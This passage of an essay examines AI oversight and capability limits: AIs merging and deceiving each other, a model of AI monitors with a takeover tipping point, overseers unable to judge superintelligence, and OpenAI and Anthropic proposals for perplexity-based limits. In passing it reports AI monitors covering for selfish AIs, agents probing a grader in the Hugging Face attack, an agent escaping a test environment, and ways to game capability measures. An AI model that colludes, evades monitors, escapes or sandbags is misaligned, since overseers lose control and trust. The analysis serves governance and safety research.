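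AIs that wanted to merge would first have to bargain over the formula. The AI that wants telescopes would prefer 70 per cent to 60, and each would have a reason to exaggerate how well it would do in a fight. They would also have to guard against deception, since an AI could misrepresent its goals or hold back some computers to use after the merger. Human companies have similar problems when they merge, even though courts can punish fraud.

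Dai replied that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to ensure it was mutual. He also thought designers could try many more kinds of mind than evolution had, and would favour those that coordinate well because they would outcompete the rest. Lying would become harder if two AIs could inspect each other's programs, or jointly build a successor and watch each step. Nobody knows whether this would work for systems as complicated as present AI models, which their developers cannot fully interpret.

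Barnett also expected AIs to gradually get better at coordinating, so people would notice the danger in time to respond. That would help only if people could see AIs coordinating, and OpenAI was slow to notice coordination among its own agents.

### When the monitors are AIs

People could use AIs to monitor other AIs and punish those that misbehave. Mohseni examines whether this would keep a population of AIs aligned when some keep more resources than others. An aligned AI leaves part of its resources to people, so it has less to spend on growth. Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources and each earns 10 per cent a year on them. One group gives a fifth of its earnings to people and so grows by 8 per cent a year, while the other gives nothing. After 50 years, the first group's share of their combined resources has fallen from a half to about 29 per cent.

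To prevent this, selfish AIs must expect to lose at least as much in penalties as aligned AIs give away. A court could impose these penalties, but so could a developer who retires a misbehaving system or customers who stop using it.

In Mohseni's version, monitors catch a selfish AI with probability *q*, and an AI that is caught loses a fraction *σ* of its resources. If aligned AIs leave people a share *x*, selfish ones spread whenever *σq* is less than *x*. Suppose *x* is 0.2, monitors catch 80 per cent of selfish AIs, and those they catch lose half of their resources. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is more than 0.2, so selfish AIs die out.

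The chance of detection falls if the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they watch, because selfish monitors do not report other selfish AIs. If 40 per cent of that population is selfish, only 60 per cent of monitors do their job, and the chance falls from 80 per cent to 48 per cent.

| Selfish share of the population | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Result when aligned AIs give away 0.2 |
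|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 0.36 | Selfish AIs die out |
| 40% | 48% | 0.24 | Selfish AIs die out |
| 50% | 40% | 0.20 | Tipping point |
| 60% | 32% | 0.16 | Selfish AIs take over |

Below the tipping point the population repairs itself. Above it, each additional selfish AI makes the next one harder to catch. The formula is

tipping point = 1 − *x* / (*σq*₀),

where *q*₀ is the chance of detection when every monitor is honest. If AIs became better at hiding and *q*₀ fell from 80 per cent to 50, the tipping point would drop from a half to a fifth. If *q*₀ fell to 40 per cent, even a few selfish AIs could eventually take over. Harsher penalties help, and taking everything from those caught would raise the original tipping point to three quarters. Generosity has the opposite effect. If aligned AIs left people 0.4 of the resources instead of 0.2, the original penalties would no longer be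 enough to stop selfish AIs from spreading.

The model assumes that AIs that keep more for themselves also multiply faster. But developers decide which systems to copy, and they might choose trustworthy ones, as breeders choose tame animals. A company under pressure from competitors, however, may copy whichever system earns the most. The model also assumes that monitors fail in proportion to the number of selfish AIs. If one update gave every copy of a monitoring model the same fault, they could all fail together, and the population could suddenly pass its tipping point.

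Mohseni recommends monitors from outside the population they watch. Humans would meet this condition, but the investigation of the July attack showed that people cannot read agents' records fast enough without help from AI. Simpler programs, or AI models trained separately and only for monitoring, could do some of the reading. People would still need to test those monitors on cases with known answers, including examples of AIs covering for each other.

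## Proposals to limit how far AI may exceed human ability

People can test a monitor on cases with known answers only while they can work out the answers themselves, so every safeguard that ends in a human judgement gets weaker as the capability gap between AI and humans grows. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree to keep this gap within limits, and Anthropic replied in December. These proposals would deliberately preserve the comparable capability that people have always had without arranging it.

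### Overseers who cannot judge the work

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled can understand each other. He uses central banks to show how accountability depends on this. Most politicians know less about interest rates than central bankers do, but they can still hold a central bank to account. The bank publishes minutes of its meetings, and its leaders have to answer legislators' questions. If the minutes are vague, legislators can ask harder questions, and if the answers are evasive, politicians can replace the leaders.

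All three checks work because legislators, with help from their economists, can tell whether the bank is doing its job. If a far more capable AI system set interest rates instead, legislators could still read its records and question it, but they could not follow the records or judge the answers. If unemployment rose, they could not tell whether the AI had caused the rise or prevented something worse, so they would not know when to remove it.

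Rost applies six tests to a superintelligent authority that has limited powers and at least tries to do its job. It fails four of them:

- **Legitimacy:** citizens could not follow the reasons for its decisions.
- **Non-domination:** people could not effectively contest what it did.
- **Limited scope:** its powers would tend to spread, because it could always do the next task better than a human institution.
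- **Resilience:** other institutions might not cope if it failed or people had to switch it off.

He thinks better institutional design could fix the problems of scope and resilience, but that legitimacy and non-domination require new political theory. He also finds serious trouble with the remaining tests, accountability and whether people could correct the system or shut it down, since a superintelligence that accepts correction is accepting a constraint it could overcome.

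Rost's conclusion follows partly from his definitions. He calls a capability gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for such checks to work, but he does not say how large that gap is. He also considers only a single AI, though he acknowledges that several AIs with different goals might check each other. Legislators who used a second AI to judge the first would still need a way to judge the second.

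### Perplexity

Limiting how far AI may exceed human ability requires a measure of AI ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model first learns to predict text one token at a time, a stage called pretraining. At each point, it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it gave the token that actually came next a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. Its uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens the first time and among eight the second. Perplexity, which falls as prediction improves, is the geometric mean of these numbers, here the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4.

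Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call pretraining loss. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual for this measure, its perplexity was *e*^0.99, or about 2.7. The table converts this and other figures from overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

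| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | about 2.0 | about 50% |

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities appear mainly when models get better at prediction. He does not know which abilities the next improvement will bring, and thinks developers may not be testing for them. A general measure could therefore give some warning of abilities that tests of particular skills would miss.

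OpenAI's figures also suggest there may be little time to agree on a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. However, OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change is an artefact of the measurement.

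### Limits relative to people

Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross the first limit until people had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current method, monitoring a model's written reasoning, because he expects that method to become less reliable as models improve.

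OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

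In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and three colleagues found that people were worse at predicting tokens than even small language models of the time. Measured by perplexity, AI passed human ability years ago, when it still could not do most office jobs, so perplexity does not measure how far AI exceeds people. To set a limit, researchers would have to test each generation of models to find out what people can still supervise at a given perplexity.

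Under the proposal, limits would loosen as people become more capable. If "people" includes people using AI, each better model would make people more capable and so justify a higher limit. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too harsh on the second principle, which would stop a company that could not show adequate safeguards. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, so it is hard to tell what they would be giving up.

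### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes OpenAI's figures and publishes Anthropic's own. He agrees that companies should pace development, and he particularly wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. But he has three objections to relying on pretraining loss.

The measure does not capture what models learn after pretraining. In a later stage called reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports these figures for four OpenAI models.

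| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at prediction, but o3 scored 22 points higher. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress at that rate. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

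Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining. A limit on pretraining just below GPT-4's level would therefore have held back little of OpenAI's progress in those years. Such a limit would matter more now, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

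Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. For instance, perplexity depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models both give the right word a probability of 1/4. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 4. The other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2, though it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any shared limit.

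Measuring uncertainty per letter instead of per token would solve that problem, but a company could also make its model's score worse on purpose. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, so its perplexity is infinite however capable it is. An auditor would notice a handicap this crude, but might miss a subtler one.

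The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. They might train smaller models and then train them harder on tasks, which could be less safe. Rewarding a model for its score can teach it to raise the score without doing the task as intended, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how a grader worked. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also points out that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models. They might then make a large jump as soon as the limit loosened.

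Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures fit the purpose better because the second tests whether people can still supervise the model. But a model that can detect a test might behave well until the test ends, and Pachocki expects models to get better at detecting tests. Perplexity is harder for the model itself to fake, since a base model simply predicts text. Using both kinds of measure would be sensible.

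### Who would check

As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman's essay names no one to check that companies obey the limits and no penalty for breaking them. Madison would have called such limits "parchment barriers." Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. But an auditor has little incentive to report violations by a company that chooses and pays it.

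Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a company is obeying a limit without the company's help. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with far less computing than outside experts had estimated, so the size of its data centres would have been a poor guide to those models. A company's most capable model may also be one that it uses internally and has not announced. Kaplan therefore suggests placing independent auditors inside the companies.

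The draft SAFE AI Act, a bill in the United States Congress, would give this job to the government. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models, and government evaluators would work inside AI companies. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Neither company could impose such limits on a rival through its essay.

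These powers would supply the means Madison asked for, and evaluators who answer to a regulator would be more independent than auditors who answer to a company. But the bill is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Log-perplexity would fall by about 0.23 in that time at the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for 2026. That drop is almost three times the gap between the model that began producing major results in mathematics and the far end of the range where Pachocki expects the next surprises.

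A government might also use its power over the pace of AI development selectively. A president who depended on one company's AI for defence could exempt that company and hold back its rivals, widening the gap between them. Courts and legislators would need to see the evaluators' findings to prevent this.

### Many copies below the limit

Even a perfectly enforced limit on each AI system's ability would not limit the number of systems. Under the illustrative rule, ten AI systems that are each ten times as strong as a person have a combined strength of 100. If each system were limited to twice a person's strength, 50 copies would match that total, and making the extra 40 would take only more computing power.

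Speed has a similar effect. An AI that is no better than a skilled worker but ten times as fast does a 40-hour week's work in four hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that even if AI abilities stayed at their present level, a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000, because each employee would direct many agents. One of Anthropic's models found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in the first weeks of a security project, faster than people could fix them.

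The clearest example is the attack on Hugging Face, where the danger came from hundreds of model copies working together. The main model was comparable in scale to one already on sale, so a limit that allowed that product would probably not have prevented the attack.

However, numbers cannot always make up for ability. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. If inventing a new kind of weapon takes an insight beyond any system below the limit, a million copies of such a system might never have it. The limit would also make each system's work easier for people to follow, as Rost's overseers need, although they could read only a small part of what a million copies produced.

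A limit meant to preserve comparable capability would therefore have to cover more than each system's ability. It could also restrict how many copies a company runs on one task, how fast they work, and which of them can exchange messages. Pachocki's "other measurements" could include these. Such restrictions might be easier to check than perplexity, since an auditor can count the chips that run the copies, but they would cost companies more, because customers pay for large numbers of fast agents.

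### How much time a limit would buy

A limit that companies can partly get round may still slow them down. Ivanov estimated the slowdown from 19 models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models overall gained 13.3 points a year. If the same ratio held under a limit, progress would continue at about 52 per cent of its former speed, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. At that speed, a gain of 20 points would take almost three years instead of one and a half.

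Ivanov warns that this may not apply to the leading companies' private models. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so he treats halving the speed as the most a limit could achieve. An extra year and a half would still give researchers time to develop better monitors, legislators time to pass the rules that need 18 months to take effect, and workers time to bargain while employers still need them. If the limit loosened before any of this happened, it would only have postponed the problem.

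The benefit also depends on who joins. Suppose one company accepts the limit and advances by 6.9 points a year, while an equally capable rival refuses and advances by 13.3. After two years the rival is almost 13 points ahead, nearly a year's progress at its own rate. If the company that accepts the limit instead starts three months ahead, it loses that lead in about six months. The limit would then have created the kind of capability gap it was meant to prevent, with the company less willing to accept restraint in the lead.

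OpenAI has given the competitive cost of pausing alone as a reason for shared rules. After an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment in September, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models, and Altman and Brockman wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost". Yet Altman has also said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company can support shared rules and also follow this principle only if it sometimes stops alone and accepts the loss. Anthropic did so on a small scale in late November, when it delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks.

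An agreement could reduce the risk by taking effect only once every leading company had joined, and by lapsing if any of them broke it. Each company would then know that if it cheated, it would soon lose the benefit of its rivals' restraint. As in Weingast's model, this works only if everyone can tell when someone has crossed the limit, so the companies would need a common test and auditors they all trusted.

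An American law could make American companies take part, but it could not bind a foreign government that wanted the most capable AI for its army. In September Altman asked the United Nations Security Council for shared international standards. Such standards could fail if some of the governments that signed them had reasons to break them, as happened in Ethiopia with the European ban on firearms for Africa.
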